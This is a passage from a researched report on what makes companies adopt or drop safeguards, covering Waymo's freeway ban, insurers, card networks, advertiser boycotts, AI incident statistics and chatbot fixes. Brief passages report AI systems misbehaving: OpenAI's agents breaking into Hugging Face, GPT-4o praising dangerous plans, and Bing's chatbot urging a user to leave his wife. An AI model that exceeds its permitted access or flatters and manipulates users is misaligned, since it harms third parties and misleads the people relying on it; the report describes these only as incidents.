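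On 11 November 2026 the department changed that permit to ban Waymo's cars from California's freeways. Two incidents in the San Francisco Bay Area led to the ban (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Three cars entered a closed construction zone on Highway 101, and another car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Waymo said the incidents at the construction site caused no collisions or injuries. The department acted because the cars kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrective measures. Waymo had already halted freeway rides once that year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

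By 17 November Waymo had paused freeway rides everywhere, though the ban applied only in California. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists the other affected areas as Phoenix, Miami and Austin. By contrast, the gaming site Poki had changed its privacy settings only in the UK.

The difference may be partly that companies can easily vary privacy settings by country, whereas a car that misreads a construction zone in California will probably misread one in Arizona. Legal risk may also have mattered, because after a regulator had called its cars an imminent hazard, Waymo would have struggled to argue in court that a crash in Phoenix was unforeseeable.

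The department clearly caused the halt in California. The ban is the most likely trigger for the pause elsewhere, but the incidents alone might have led Waymo to stop, as it had earlier in the year. Waymo called the wider pause temporary, so it doesn't yet count as a lasting safeguard.

### What separates strong rules from weak ones

The table compares these cases with a rule in the EU's Digital Services Act that bans platforms from targeting adverts at children based on profiles of their behaviour.

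| Rule | What it required | Deadline | What a company risked | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK children's code | High privacy by default | One year | Fine of up to 4% of worldwide revenue | 25 default protections at four companies in 2021 |
| EU ban on profiling children for adverts | An end to one practice | Fixed date | Fine of up to 6% of worldwide revenue | All four companies announced changes before the ban applied |
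| US children's privacy rule, as applied to YouTube from 2013 | Parental consent for tracking | Already in force | Fines that the FTC had not yet sought from YouTube | No comparable change for six years |
| FTC's order against YouTube, 2019 | Labels for children's videos | About four months | Further penalties | No personalised adverts or comments on those videos |
| California's breach notification law | A warning after a breach | None for improving security | Lawsuits and lost customers | Server software 10 to 15 days newer |
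| Change to Waymo's permit, 2026 | No driving on freeways | Immediate | Loss of the permit | Freeway rides halted across the country |

The clearest evidence that specific requirements work better comes from companies that faced both a precise rule and a vague one. Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap all restricted targeted advertising to children, which the EU act bans. Over the same years they made only four announcements about age checks, which the laws encouraged without saying how or when to do them. Age checks may also threaten more revenue than the advertising limits do. Wood cites an estimate that six large platforms earned almost $11 billion from advertising to American users under 18 in 2022. But age checks became common after detailed rules under the Online Safety Act took effect in July 2025, which suggests that the vagueness had mattered too.

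A specific rule can also discourage companies from doing more than it requires. Under the Online Safety Act, a company that follows the regulator's codes has met its legal duty. Posos Devrani argues that this makes the codes a ceiling, because a company gains no legal benefit from going further.

A deadline and a credible penalty together seem to get companies to adopt safeguards. YouTube had a clear legal duty from 2013, but no date by which anyone would check its compliance. The children's code had both a deadline and a credible penalty, and companies acted before the ICO could fine anyone under it. Companies also acted early in 2023, making more changes as the EU and UK online safety laws approached. Companies that move early probably expect the regulator to enforce the rule. If enforcement then proves weak, they have less reason to keep making changes, which may be part of why the four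 largest platforms turned to user tools.

Early action can also mislead researchers, because comparing platforms before and after the code took full effect would understate its impact.

The gap between the children's code and the breach laws is probably smaller than it appears in the table, because researchers judged them by different standards. Wood counted the changes companies reported, while most studies of breach laws measured software, breaches or identity theft. By Wood's standard, the new technology executives that Kim and colleagues found would count as a success for the breach laws. Nobody has yet measured how much harm the children's code has prevented.

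The British government has decided that the existing rules are not enough. In June 2026 it announced plans to ban social media companies from serving children under 16. In July it added default protections for 16- and 17-year-olds covering overnight use and infinite scroll.

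## What can insurers, card networks, advertisers and app stores compel?

A commercial gatekeeper, such as an insurer or a card network, needs only a contract to stop a company from trading, while a regulator usually needs a law and months of procedure. The gatekeeper sets a condition, checks in some way that the company meets it, and can withdraw something the company needs if it doesn't. The threat is strongest when the company would feel the loss within days and has no alternative. Gatekeepers mostly act to protect themselves, though, so the safeguards they obtain don't always protect the people most at risk.

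### Insurers and the second login step

Cyber insurers began to require multi-factor login, which adds a second login step, because ransomware was costing them money. The technology was already old by then. US insurers' losses on cyber policies rose from under 30% of premiums in 2018 to 70% in 2020, according to ITPro's *Cyber insurance premiums increased by a third in the last 12 months*. An underwriting manager at the insurer AXA XL told Jacobs and Javed (2022) that ransomware attacks had quadrupled over those two years, and that the company was reassessing all its cyber policies.

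Cyber insurers raised their prices steeply. The largest US carriers collected 92% more in cyber premiums in 2021 than in 2020, and ProgramBusiness' *Insurers Raise Cyber Rates Significantly Amid Costly Losses* (2022) attributes most of that increase to higher rates rather than more cover. The broker RPS reports that nearly all cyber insurers also began requiring multi-factor login in 2021.

Another broker, Marsh McLennan, listed 12 controls, including tested backups and staff training. Its *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* warned that a business lacking any one of them was more likely to be refused cover, and that some organisations had found cover nearly impossible to buy. Insurers have published little about how many applicants they turned away.

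By then many companies relied on the cover. The share of one global broker's clients with cyber insurance had grown from 26% in 2016 to 47% in 2020, according to *Cyber Insurance* (2021), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. The UK Government's *Insuring Resilience* reports that 65% of small and medium-sized firms had to meet specific security requirements as a condition of cover, and that half of those spent between £5,000 and £25,000 doing so.

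People in the industry think pressure from insurers worked. *Between a rock and a hard(ening) place* (Mott, Turner and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews and a workshop with 96 professionals, mostly in Britain. It concludes that ransomware had made insurance harder to get, which raised the security standard buyers had to meet, especially for backups and multi-factor login. Some organisations could not get insurance at all, in some cases because of their industry, however good their security was.

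### Do insurers' conditions make anyone safer?

A condition of cover improves security only if the control works and the client really uses it. Marsh McLennan tested the first point by matching clients' answers to a security questionnaire with a year of claims and incident notices, from November 2020 to November 2021. For each control it calculated

signal strength = P(incident | no control) ÷ P(incident | control)

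A result above 1 means that organisations with the control had fewer incidents. Multi-factor login scored 1.25 for remote access, 0.85 for administrators' accounts and 0.84 for critical data. Requiring it in all three places scored 1.44. So it seems to help when a company applies it everywhere, and a company that switches it on in one place to satisfy an insurer may gain nothing.

The highest score, 5.58, went to software that automatically enforces secure settings across a company's computers. Most insurers had been asking about other things first. But 96% of the organisations already had such software, so the score compares them with the unusual 4% without it, which may have been careless in many other ways. The companies also supplied all the answers themselves.

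Law professor Daniel Schwarcz and policy scholar Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers can measure security. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025), they point out that insurers rely on questionnaires, which can't reveal that a company forgot to protect its old accounts. Most insurers therefore set prices by revenue and industry, so a client that improves its security doesn't pay less.

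Insurers have also seldom checked the answers. *Post-Incident Audits on Cyber Insurance Discounts* (2019) found only one case in which an insurer had refused to pay because the client had not followed the promised practices. In a prominent later case, Travelers asked a court in July 2022 to cancel the policy of an Illinois electronics manufacturer that had attested to using multi-factor login but, according to Travelers, used it only to protect its firewall. The manufacturer agreed to give up the policy.

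The optimists and the sceptics are partly describing different tools, since insurers can offer discounts or refuse cover. Refusing cover to anyone without multi-factor login takes less information than setting a fair discount, because the insurer only has to check whether a client uses it, not work out how much safer one client is than another. A change in the think tank RUSI's assessment is consistent with this. An earlier RUSI paper, covered in Help Net Security's *Cyber insurance failing to live up to expectations*, concluded that insurance had not improved security practice. By July 2023, after the refusals, RUSI's *No evidence organizations with cyberinsurance more likely to pay ransom* (2023) reported growing evidence that insurance was raising minimum standards, particularly at smaller firms.

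The effect of insurers' conditions on security is still uncertain. In Hajizada and colleagues' study of ransomware victims, the comparison organisations had products in no more of the four core security categories in 2022 than in 2018, although insurers had tightened their conditions in between. The study counted products, so it would miss a company that switched on multi-factor login in software it already owned.

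### Card networks

Visa, Mastercard and three smaller card networks agreed on a common security standard in December 2004. It has 12 main requirements, such as encrypting card numbers sent over public networks and changing default passwords on equipment. The networks enforce it by fining the bank that processes a shop's card payments, and the bank then passes the fine on to the shop or stops processing its payments. Large retailers must hire an outside assessor every year, while small ones fill in a questionnaire.

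The standard had little effect until Visa set deadlines and backed them with fines and rewards. In early 2006, only about 12% of the largest US merchants had shown that they complied. That December, Visa announced fines of up to $25,000 a month for each large merchant that missed a deadline in 2007, and $20 million in rewards for banks whose merchants complied. By Visa's count, the share had risen to 77% by the end of 2007.

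Compliance didn't guarantee security. The retailer Target passed its assessment in September 2013, and about two months later criminals began stealing card numbers from its tills, eventually taking 40 million. An assessor sees a company's systems at only one moment, and an insurer's annual questionnaire has the same weakness.

The card networks found a method for dealing with counterfeit cards that needed no inspection. A chip card produces a new code for each purchase, so a thief who copies the data can't make a working duplicate of the chip. The bank that issued a card had usually paid for counterfeit fraud. From 1 October 2015, a US shop had to pay instead if it accepted a counterfeit chip card and had no chip reader. The number of US shops accepting chip cards rose from 392,000 in September 2015 to 2.7 million by the end of 2017. Visa reported that counterfeit fraud at shops with chip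 readers fell by 76% over about the same period.

Most shops adopted chip technology because of the change in who paid for fraud. Visa had announced the date of that change in August 2011, more than two years before the Target breach. The breach led Target to bring forward its $100 million chip programme by about six months. Criminals moved online, where the chip gives no protection. The Federal Reserve estimated that in-person card fraud fell from $3.7 billion in 2015 to $2.9 billion in 2016, while remote fraud rose from $3.4 billion to $4.6 billion. Because the change was expensive at petrol pumps, the networks postponed the date for them from 2017 to 2021.

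Card networks can move much faster against a single website. On 4 December 2020 the New York Times published a column by Nicholas Kristof about videos of child sexual abuse and rape on Pornhub, one of the world's most visited pornography sites. Visa and Mastercard said they would investigate. On 8 December Pornhub limited uploads to users whose identity it had verified. On 10 December Mastercard said it had found illegal material on the site and ended payments there, and Visa suspended them. On 14 December Pornhub removed every video from an unverified source, which cut its library from about 13 million to about 3 million videos.

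The column and the networks' response came so close together that their effects are hard to separate. But a petition against Pornhub with about two million signatures had not led to such a purge, and the site removed most of its videos only after losing the payments. The networks very likely triggered the removal, and their announced investigation probably contributed to the upload rule. This kind of pressure is also blunt, since many of the ten million videos removed were presumably legal.

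### Three advertiser boycotts

Advertisers have had much more varied results. The table compares three campaigns.

| | YouTube, 2017 | Facebook, 2020 | X, from 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What advertisers wanted | Their adverts kept away from extremist videos | Less hate speech and misinformation on the whole site | Moderation like that under the previous owners |
| Dependence on large brands | High | Low | High |
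| Control | Founders with a majority of votes | Founder with a majority of votes | One dominant owner, company no longer listed |
| Revenue | Kept growing | Up 22% in the following quarter on a year earlier | Advertising down by about half by July 2023 |
| Response | Stricter defaults for adverts within days | Labels on some posts, an outside audit | Tools for placing adverts, then lawsuits |

In March 2017, after the Times of London found adverts running beside extremist videos, the British government, the Guardian and the French advertising group Havas withdrew their spending from YouTube. Google announced safer default settings for adverts four days later. In April it stopped placing adverts on channels with fewer than 10,000 views in total, and in January 2018 it raised the threshold to 1,000 subscribers and 4,000 hours of viewing a year. These rules protected advertisers, but the extremist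 videos could often stay up without adverts.

A smaller boycott two years later did more for children. In February 2019 Disney, Nestlé and others paused their adverts after a YouTube user showed how paedophiles were using the comments under videos of children. YouTube began switching off comments on most videos featuring minors within 11 days of the exposé.

More than a thousand advertisers, including Unilever and Coca-Cola, joined the boycott of Facebook in July 2020. But Facebook had over eight million advertisers, and the 100 largest supplied only about 16% of its revenue. Most were small businesses that had few other ways to find customers so cheaply. Mark Zuckerberg told staff that the company would not change its policies over a threat to a small part of its revenue. Facebook did agree to label rule-breaking posts that it left up as newsworthy, and to allow an outside audit of how it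 measured harmful content.

X, then called Twitter, should have been easier for advertisers to influence, because about 85% of its advertising revenue came from campaigns to promote brands, which companies can pause without losing sales that week. After Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022 and dismissed many of its moderators, General Motors, Volkswagen and others stopped advertising. Musk introduced controls over where adverts appeared, but did not restore the old rules. In November 2023 he publicly told departing advertisers, with an expletive, to stay away. In August 2024 X sued an alliance of advertisers that set common standards for deciding where to advertise, and the alliance closed within days.

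YouTube probably conceded more than Facebook because a larger share of its revenue came from a few large brands. Founders controlled both companies, so ownership doesn't explain the difference. The size of the request also matters, because keeping a company's adverts off certain videos is much easier than changing what billions of people may post. Ownership does help explain X's response, since Musk could accept losses that the directors of a listed company would have struggled to defend.

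Advertising boycotts may become harder to organise. In June 2025 the FTC allowed the advertising groups Omnicom and Interpublic to merge on condition that they did not agree with others to steer spending away from publishers because of the publishers' political views.

### Tumblr and the App Store

Apple can make a stronger threat than any single advertiser, because iPhone owners in most countries can install apps only from its store. On 16 November 2018 Apple removed Tumblr, a blogging site then owned by the telecoms company Verizon, after child sexual abuse images had got past Tumblr's filters. On 3 December Tumblr announced a ban on nearly all adult content, which it began enforcing two weeks later. Apple restored the app in December.

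After the ban, visits to Tumblr fell by about 30% between December and February. Apple's complaint had concerned illegal images, but the ban covered legal ones too, as did Pornhub's purge two years later. Forbidding a whole category takes less work than judging each post, and a gatekeeper such as Apple is unlikely to object.

Apple may not have been the original cause of the ban. A former employee told Vox that Tumblr had been preparing it for months because Verizon wanted to sell more advertising. If so, the app's removal probably determined only the ban's timing.

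### Insurers and AI

Cyber insurers set conditions for cover in response to ransomware, but most insurers have so far responded to AI by seeking the right to exclude it. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), by the Washington think tank CSIS, counts more than 60 US insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026. State regulators had approved over 80% of such requests by April. W.R. Berkley proposed excluding any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Some insurers may never use the exclusions, and AIG has no current plans to. But *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026) reports insurance specialist Erin Kenneally's view that many companies have lost cover without realising it.

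Insurers mainly worry that they can't see how clients use AI, and that a flaw in one popular model could produce thousands of claims at once. They began retreating from AI coverage before the most publicised AI incident of 2026. On 10 July, the organisation that drafts standard US policy wording confirmed that it was working on exclusions for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. Eleven days later, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

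A few insurers do offer cover in return for safeguards. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company certifies AI agents and insures them for up to $50 million per client. Its named clients include ElevenLabs, which makes voice-generating software. Munich Re insured a mortgage-screening tool after evaluating it, and Beazley asks applicants how they govern their use of AI. CSIS does not name any frontier developer that has changed its models to get such cover.

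The sums involved suggest that insurers have little leverage over OpenAI. The company reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for AI risks. It had raised $60 billion from investors, according to Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025), so losing the whole policy would remove protection worth at most 0.5% of that sum. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have considered using investors' money to settle lawsuits. Anthropic acknowledges in its share prospectus that a catastrophic incident could exceed what insurers are able to cover, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. It still went ahead with its plans to sell shares.

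Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that governments could give insurers real power over frontier developers. Developers would have to insure against catastrophes, preferably through one specialist insurer they jointly own, and could not self-insure. An insurer with few clients and a huge potential loss would have good reason to inspect them closely, and no rival could undercut it by asking fewer questions. Trout works for AIUC, which might benefit from more demand for AI insurance. Schwarcz and Wolff think direct regulation is the only workable route, because the data for pricing AI risks barely exists and goes out of date quickly. Trout's plan would remove the competition that weakened cyber insurers, but it would not supply the missing data.

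Insurers might also reach developers indirectly, through their customers. After the Hugging Face break-in, the law firm Browne Jacobson suggested in *When AI goes off-script* that organisations with documented limits on what their AI agents can access would probably find it easier to get insurance. Those organisations could then demand better controls from the developer. The Snowflake thefts of 2024 show how slowly this can work, since insurers had required multi-factor login from their own clients for about three years before Snowflake made it the default.

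### Have gatekeepers changed a frontier developer?

Card networks have influenced a smaller AI company. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image-generating models, banned models that depict real people, citing new laws and pressure from payment companies. App stores have been more cautious with a larger company. In January 2026 three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and its AI chatbot, Grok, over sexualised images of real people, but both apps stayed available. Advertisers had almost no leverage over AI developers until OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in early 2026.

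Large customers have won one clear change, which concerns their own data. Until March 2023, unless businesses opted out, OpenAI could train its models on text they sent through its API, which connects other companies' software to the models. After that, OpenAI needed businesses to opt in before it could train on the text. Several banks had restricted their staff's use of ChatGPT shortly before the change. In May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told CNBC that the company had changed its plans because customers clearly did not want it to train on their data.

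A company loses nothing by crediting its customers, so that statement alone would be weak evidence. It is more convincing because developers gave less protection to users with less bargaining power. OpenAI kept training on ordinary ChatGPT users' conversations unless they objected. Anthropic adopted a similar default for consumers in August 2025 but exempted its business customers.

Even large customers have had less success negotiating who pays when a model causes harm. OpenAI's standard terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. CSIS reports that big companies routinely accept terms from AI developers that they would refuse from other suppliers, because they have only a handful of developers to choose from. People outside the contract have even less leverage. Hugging Face, which had no contract with OpenAI at the time of the break-in, asked OpenAI for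 a full log of what the agents had done and $100 million worth of computing power for community defences. OpenAI had not agreed to either request when CSIS published.

The US Department of Defense, one of the largest customers, wanted fewer restrictions. In early 2026 the department, which now calls itself the Department of War, pressed Anthropic to drop its bans on using its model Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused. By June the department had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work to other suppliers, according to Fortune (2026).

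## How often do incidents change nothing, and how long do safeguards last?

A safeguard followed almost every incident in the tables so far, partly because incidents that change nothing seldom become famous. Suppose that 1,000 incidents happen and 50 of them lead to safeguards. Someone who studies only those 50 safeguards will find an incident behind each one, and may conclude that incidents reliably lead to safeguards, although 95% of them did not. Studying safeguards this way shows how often an incident prompted them, P(incident | safeguard), but forecasting requires the base rate at which incidents lead to safeguards, P(safeguard | incident). Estimating that rate means also counting the incidents that changed nothing.

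Some of the famous incidents that led to safeguards followed earlier ones that had not. The Guardian reported the Cambridge Analytica leak more than two years before Facebook limited what outside apps could collect. Snap removed Snapchat's speed filter about five years after a crash in Georgia led to a lawsuit over it.

### What companies do after an AI incident

The AI Incident Database is useful for counting incidents that changed nothing, because its editors record incidents whether or not anyone fixed anything. McGregor modelled it on aviation's accident records, which he credits in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020) with part of an 81-fold fall in deaths per passenger mile since 1970. But the AI database relies mainly on press reports, while aviation has official investigators.

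*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined all 962 incidents in the database in March 2025. Since 2023 the database's editors had tagged reports that contained a response, meaning an official public statement by whoever allegedly built or ran the system. Only 48 incidents (5%) had a tagged report. Of the 163 tagged reports, only five were official statements that the developer or deployer had volunteered. (The paper once gives the total as 64, but 163 fits its other figures.) The rest mostly recorded what victims, parents or legislators did, or quoted a company blaming a supplier or the user.

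One of the five statements came from a company whose security robot had hit a 16-month-old boy in a shopping centre. Another came from Google, after its Gemini chatbot drew racially diverse Nazis. The companies promised to improve but didn't explain what they had learned or would do differently, so the statements belong on the first step of the scale.

Knowing who was responsible didn't make a response more likely. The same organisation had built and deployed the system in 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with a tagged response. Incidents where nobody knew who had built or deployed the system, usually because they involved an anonymous deepfake, made up 9.4% of all incidents but 29% of those with a response. The tags therefore partly measure public alarm. After fake nude images of students circulated at a New Jersey high school, for example, the tagged reports covered parents,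 police and lawmakers.

Richards and colleagues also suggest that organisations get better treatment than individual users. In 2016, Microsoft's chatbot Tay began posting racist messages within a day of its release, and the company answered the public outcry with a blog post. When another of its systems harmed an organisation, Microsoft opened an investigation within a month. These are only two cases, and the researchers call the evidence tentative.

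The 5% figure is probably well below the true base rate for safeguards. Journalists report a crash or a scandal but rarely the software update that follows months later, and the company may never announce it. The database also draws almost entirely on English-language media, and it misses incidents as well as safeguards. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) treats incident databases as a lower bound for most kinds of harm, even when they count some events twice.

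Studies that define a response differently find very different rates. *What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to sort what happened after 1,060 incidents in another database, AIAAIC. It classed Tay as a discontinued product because Microsoft shut it down permanently. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) searched 9,705 news articles for any response by anyone, including denying the problem. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) checked whether companies listed in the United States changed the risk warnings they must give investors.

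| Study | What counted as a response | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Popchanovska and colleagues | Any action, including denials and law enforcement | 71% of articles |
| Xiao and colleagues | Public statement by whoever caused the harm | 51% of incidents |
| Xiao and colleagues | Removal of content or recall of a product | 11.4% |
| Xiao and colleagues | Change to the AI system's design | 10.6% |
| Richards and colleagues | At least one tagged report | 5% |
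| Xiao and colleagues | End of a product or feature | 4.4% |
| Allmendinger and colleagues | New risk warning specific to the incident | 1% |

The figures from Xiao and colleagues come closest to measuring safeguards. AI companies changed a design after 10.3% of incidents, removed content or recalled a product after 9.2%, and ended a product or feature after 3.7%. An incident can appear in more than one group, so between 10.3% and 23.2% of incidents were followed by at least one of these changes, depending on how much the groups overlap.

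The lower figure includes changes that may not have lasted, and the upper one includes deletions of a single image or post. The language model's coding also matched that of human coders on only 87% of actions, so the figures for categories this small could contain large errors. Companies probably make a visible change to their products after one in ten to one in four of the incidents that reach the press, and a lasting, costly change less often.

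### Breaches with little effect

T-Mobile, the third-largest US wireless carrier, had data breaches in 2021, 2022 and 2023. In 2021, an intruder entered a test system, guessed the passwords to some servers and moved through the network to customer data. That breach affected 76.6 million people and one in 2023 affected 37 million, according to Insurance Journal (2024). Customers sued over the 2021 breach, and Tech.co's *T-Mobile Settles $30 Million Data Protection and Cybersecurity Complaint* puts the settlement at $350 million. T-Mobile also promised in 2022 to spend an extra $150 million on security, but its response to the first breach was not enough to prevent the others.

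The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecoms, acted three years after the first breach. The FCC's *In the Matter of T-Mobile US, Inc* (2024) set a penalty of $15.75 million, less than a day's profit for T-Mobile, and required the company to spend the same amount on security over two years. T-Mobile also had to divide its network so that an intruder could reach less of it, and to adopt logins that resist phishing. The FCC called these investments "long overdue" and expected them to cost about ten times the penalty. T-Mobile disputes that it broke any rule. The attackers used different methods each time, so the later breaches don't prove that T-Mobile ignored the first.

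The Equifax breach of 2017 had a large effect on Equifax and a much smaller one on other companies. Attackers got in through a flaw in Apache Struts, free software for building web applications. A patch for the flaw had been available since March. Equifax's chief executive resigned, and a later settlement required the company to spend at least $1 billion on security over five years.

Other companies that used Struts needed only to install a newer version. The security firm Sonatype counted 10,801 organisations that had downloaded a vulnerable version, according to CyberScoop's *Over 10,000 companies downloading software vulnerable to Equifax hack*. More than 8,780 kept downloading one after Equifax disclosed the theft, PYMNTS reported, so only about one in five stopped. In the second half of 2018, 65 of the world's 100 largest companies still downloaded vulnerable versions, according to Infosecurity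 Magazine's *65 Fortune 100s Downloaded Flawed Apache Struts*.

Sonatype sells tools for finding outdated software. A download also doesn't prove that a company used the program, because automated systems often fetch old components that nobody has thought about for years. Still, the result fits the ransomware study by Hajizada and colleagues, in which victims added core security products while similar organisations did not.

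Government was slow too. In the Washington Examiner's *It's been one year after the Equifax hack bombshell*, an executive at the security company McAfee said the "homework assignment" for lawmakers and regulators was "still out there". By then, Congress had made credit freezes, a user tool, free of charge.

### What the failures lacked

The table compares four of the successes with three weaker cases, including the advertiser boycott that Facebook mostly sat out.

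| Case | Clear who was responsible? | Fix ready? | Cost of fix | What outsiders could impose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blaster worm, 2003 | Yes | Yes | Low | Little | Windows firewall on by default |
| Pornhub exposé, 2020 | Yes | Yes | High | Loss of card payments within days | About ten million videos removed |
| Snapchat speed filter, 2021 | Disputed | Yes | Very low | Discovery and a jury trial | Filter removed |
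| States' trial against Meta, 2026 | Disputed | Partly | High | Large damages and court orders | Time limits for teenagers |
| T-Mobile breach, 2021 | Yes | No | High | Damages, then a small penalty | More spending, more breaches |
| Equifax breach, 2017, at other companies | No | Yes | Moderate | Almost nothing | Most kept downloading old software |
| Facebook boycott, 2020 | Yes | No | High | Loss of a little revenue | Minor concessions |

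No single column explains the results, but the size of the threat relative to the cost of the fix comes closest. The courts' formula for negligence compares the cost of a precaution with the expected loss to everyone. A company that looks only at its own finances will leave out whatever falls on other people. It will act if

C < r × L

where C is the cost of the fix, r is how much the fix reduces the chance of another incident, and L is what that incident would cost the company.

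For T-Mobile, the FCC's estimate puts the cost of the fix (C) at about $158 million. If another breach cost as much as the reported settlement and the penalty combined, the loss (L) would be about $366 million. The fix would pay for itself only if it cut the chance of another such breach by at least 43 percentage points. This leaves out lost customers and the chance of several more breaches, both of which would strengthen the case for acting. The penalty alone would have justified only a tenth of the spending, even if a repeat of it were certain.

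Before its breach, Equifax faced little pressure from consumers or regulators to protect data. Its customers are banks and other businesses, and *Why the Equifax Breach Should Not Have Mattered* (2018) describes the people whose data it holds as closer to being its product. GAO's *Consumer Data Protection* (2019) found that the US consumer finance regulator did not routinely consider data security when choosing which credit bureaus to examine. In testimony on the same work, GAO noted that the FTC could not seek civil penalties under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which covers how financial companies protect customer data.

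Companies' risk warnings to investors follow a similar pattern. Allmendinger and colleagues found that filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of incidents in which an AI system failed or was attacked, but for only 2% of those that harmed society more broadly, for example through disinformation. No particular person can sue over damage to public debate. The warnings give some idea of which harms a company expects to pay for, although they are not safeguards themselves.

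The comparison rests on seven cases, and anyone who classifies them already knows how each one ended. That makes it easy to find a strong threat behind a success.

### Safeguards that disappeared

Twitter began verifying the identities of well-known users and marking their accounts with a blue tick in June 2009, weeks after the baseball manager Tony La Russa sued over an account that impersonated him. More than 13 years later, in November 2022, it began selling the tick for $8 a month without checking identities, days after Elon Musk bought the company. Someone posing as the drug maker Eli Lilly soon announced that insulin was free. Twitter paused the sales but resumed them in December. Three years later the European Commission fined the company, by then called X, €120 million, partly because the tick misled users.

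Musk also cut the staff who enforced the rules. By May 2023, X had 30% fewer trust and safety staff worldwide than before the takeover, and 80% fewer engineers working on safety, according to figures it gave Australia's online safety regulator. X still responded to some pressure. In January 2024, days before its chief executive was due to testify to the US Senate about child safety, it said it would hire 100 moderators in Texas.

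Facebook, now Meta, brought in outside fact-checkers in December 2016, after criticism of false stories during that year's US election, and began paying them the following year. On 7 January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end the fact-checking programme in the United States and let users write corrections instead. He said the fact-checkers had been too politically biased. Donald Trump, who was about to return to office, had threatened Zuckerberg with prison. When asked whether Meta was responding to those threats, Trump replied "probably".

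Meta could easily afford the fact-checkers, but that didn't protect the programme. Outsiders who can impose a loss on a company can make it drop a safeguard as well as adopt one. European law may have helped keep the programme going in the EU, where the largest platforms must assess and reduce risks such as disinformation. But Meta also kept it running at first in countries without such a law.

Later that January, the Trump administration dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board, which had reported on Microsoft a month before the company expanded its security programme. The board was investigating how hackers linked to China had broken into several US telecoms companies. President Biden had created it by executive order, so the next president could end its work without congressional approval. Microsoft's security programme continued, but there was no longer a comparable panel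 to review it.

Binding rules can also be short-lived. In January 2025 the FCC ruled that telecoms companies had a legal duty to secure their networks, and in November, under new leadership, it withdrew the ruling.

### Safeguards that lasted

The Windows firewall is still on by default more than 20 years after Blaster, and Gmail and Facebook still encrypt their users' connections. In most countries, these safeguards have lasted without a law to keep them in place. Facebook and its outside developers took almost three years to make encryption the default, but keeping it takes little work, and removing it would take more. Since 2018 Google's Chrome browser has also labelled unencrypted sites "Not secure", so a company that dropped encryption would immediately alarm its visitors.

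A government order can still lead a company to withdraw a safeguard that is already built, popular with security experts and cheap to run. In February 2025 Apple stopped offering new users in Britain its strongest encryption for online backups, after the government had secretly ordered it to provide access to such data.

Safeguards that depend on continuing work by staff are easier to lose, because cutting staff saves money immediately, while the harm may take months to appear. These safeguards can also weaken without an announcement. Microsoft kept its mandatory security checks but broke up its separate Trustworthy Computing group in 2014, and ten years later the review board found that the company had drifted from Gates's priorities.

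A company may bring back a feature it has publicly abandoned. In November 2021 Meta stopped using face recognition on Facebook, which Allmendinger and colleagues link to outside pressure. Earlier that year a judge had approved the company's $650 million settlement of a privacy case in Illinois. In October 2024 Meta began testing the technology again, to detect scam adverts that used celebrities' faces and to help people recover their accounts. These uses are narrower than the old one, which suggested names for people in users' photos, and they may protect more people than they harm.

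## What has made AI companies protect the people who use their chatbots?

Companies usually limit or withdraw a chatbot feature within days when it embarrasses them. Protections for teenagers and for users in crisis have taken longer, and most came after families sued over deaths. The lawsuits, newspaper reports and threats of new laws often came within weeks of each other, so it is hard to tell which the companies were responding to.

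### Early embarrassments

Microsoft launched the chatbot Tay in March 2016 and withdrew it less than a day later, after it posted racist messages. In February 2023 the company added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. On 16 February the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose published a conversation in which the chatbot told him it loved him and he should leave his wife. The next day Microsoft capped conversations at five questions, explaining that long ones could confuse the model. It then removed most of this safeguard by raising the cap to six within days and to 30 by June.

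In February 2024 Google paused Gemini's ability to draw people, days after users posted its pictures of racially diverse Nazis. Google began restoring the feature six months later. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and users began sharing examples of it praising absurd or dangerous plans. OpenAI started withdrawing the update three days after releasing it. The company later admitted that some of its testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but it had released the update anyway because users in a trial liked it.

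These four fixes were quick because anyone could see the problem and the company could switch something off. The changes that Italy's data protection regulator obtained took longer. On 30 March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, partly because OpenAI did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it four weeks later. By then it had started asking Italian users about their age and had added a form that let anyone in the EU object to OpenAI training its models on their data.

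### Character.AI and its teenage users

Character.AI runs an app on which people talk with invented characters. In February 2024 Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after months of such conversations. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October, along with Google, which had hired Character.AI's founders and licensed its technology. eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors* reports that on the day she sued, Character.AI introduced changes to block sexual conversations with minors. Engineers can't make such changes in a day, so the lawsuit probably determined only when the company announced them.

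Two Texas families sued Character.AI in December 2024, and the company announced more changes three days later. TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore* reports that these included a link to a suicide prevention line when a conversation touched on self-harm and a reminder for every user after an hour of chatting. The company also promised parental controls.

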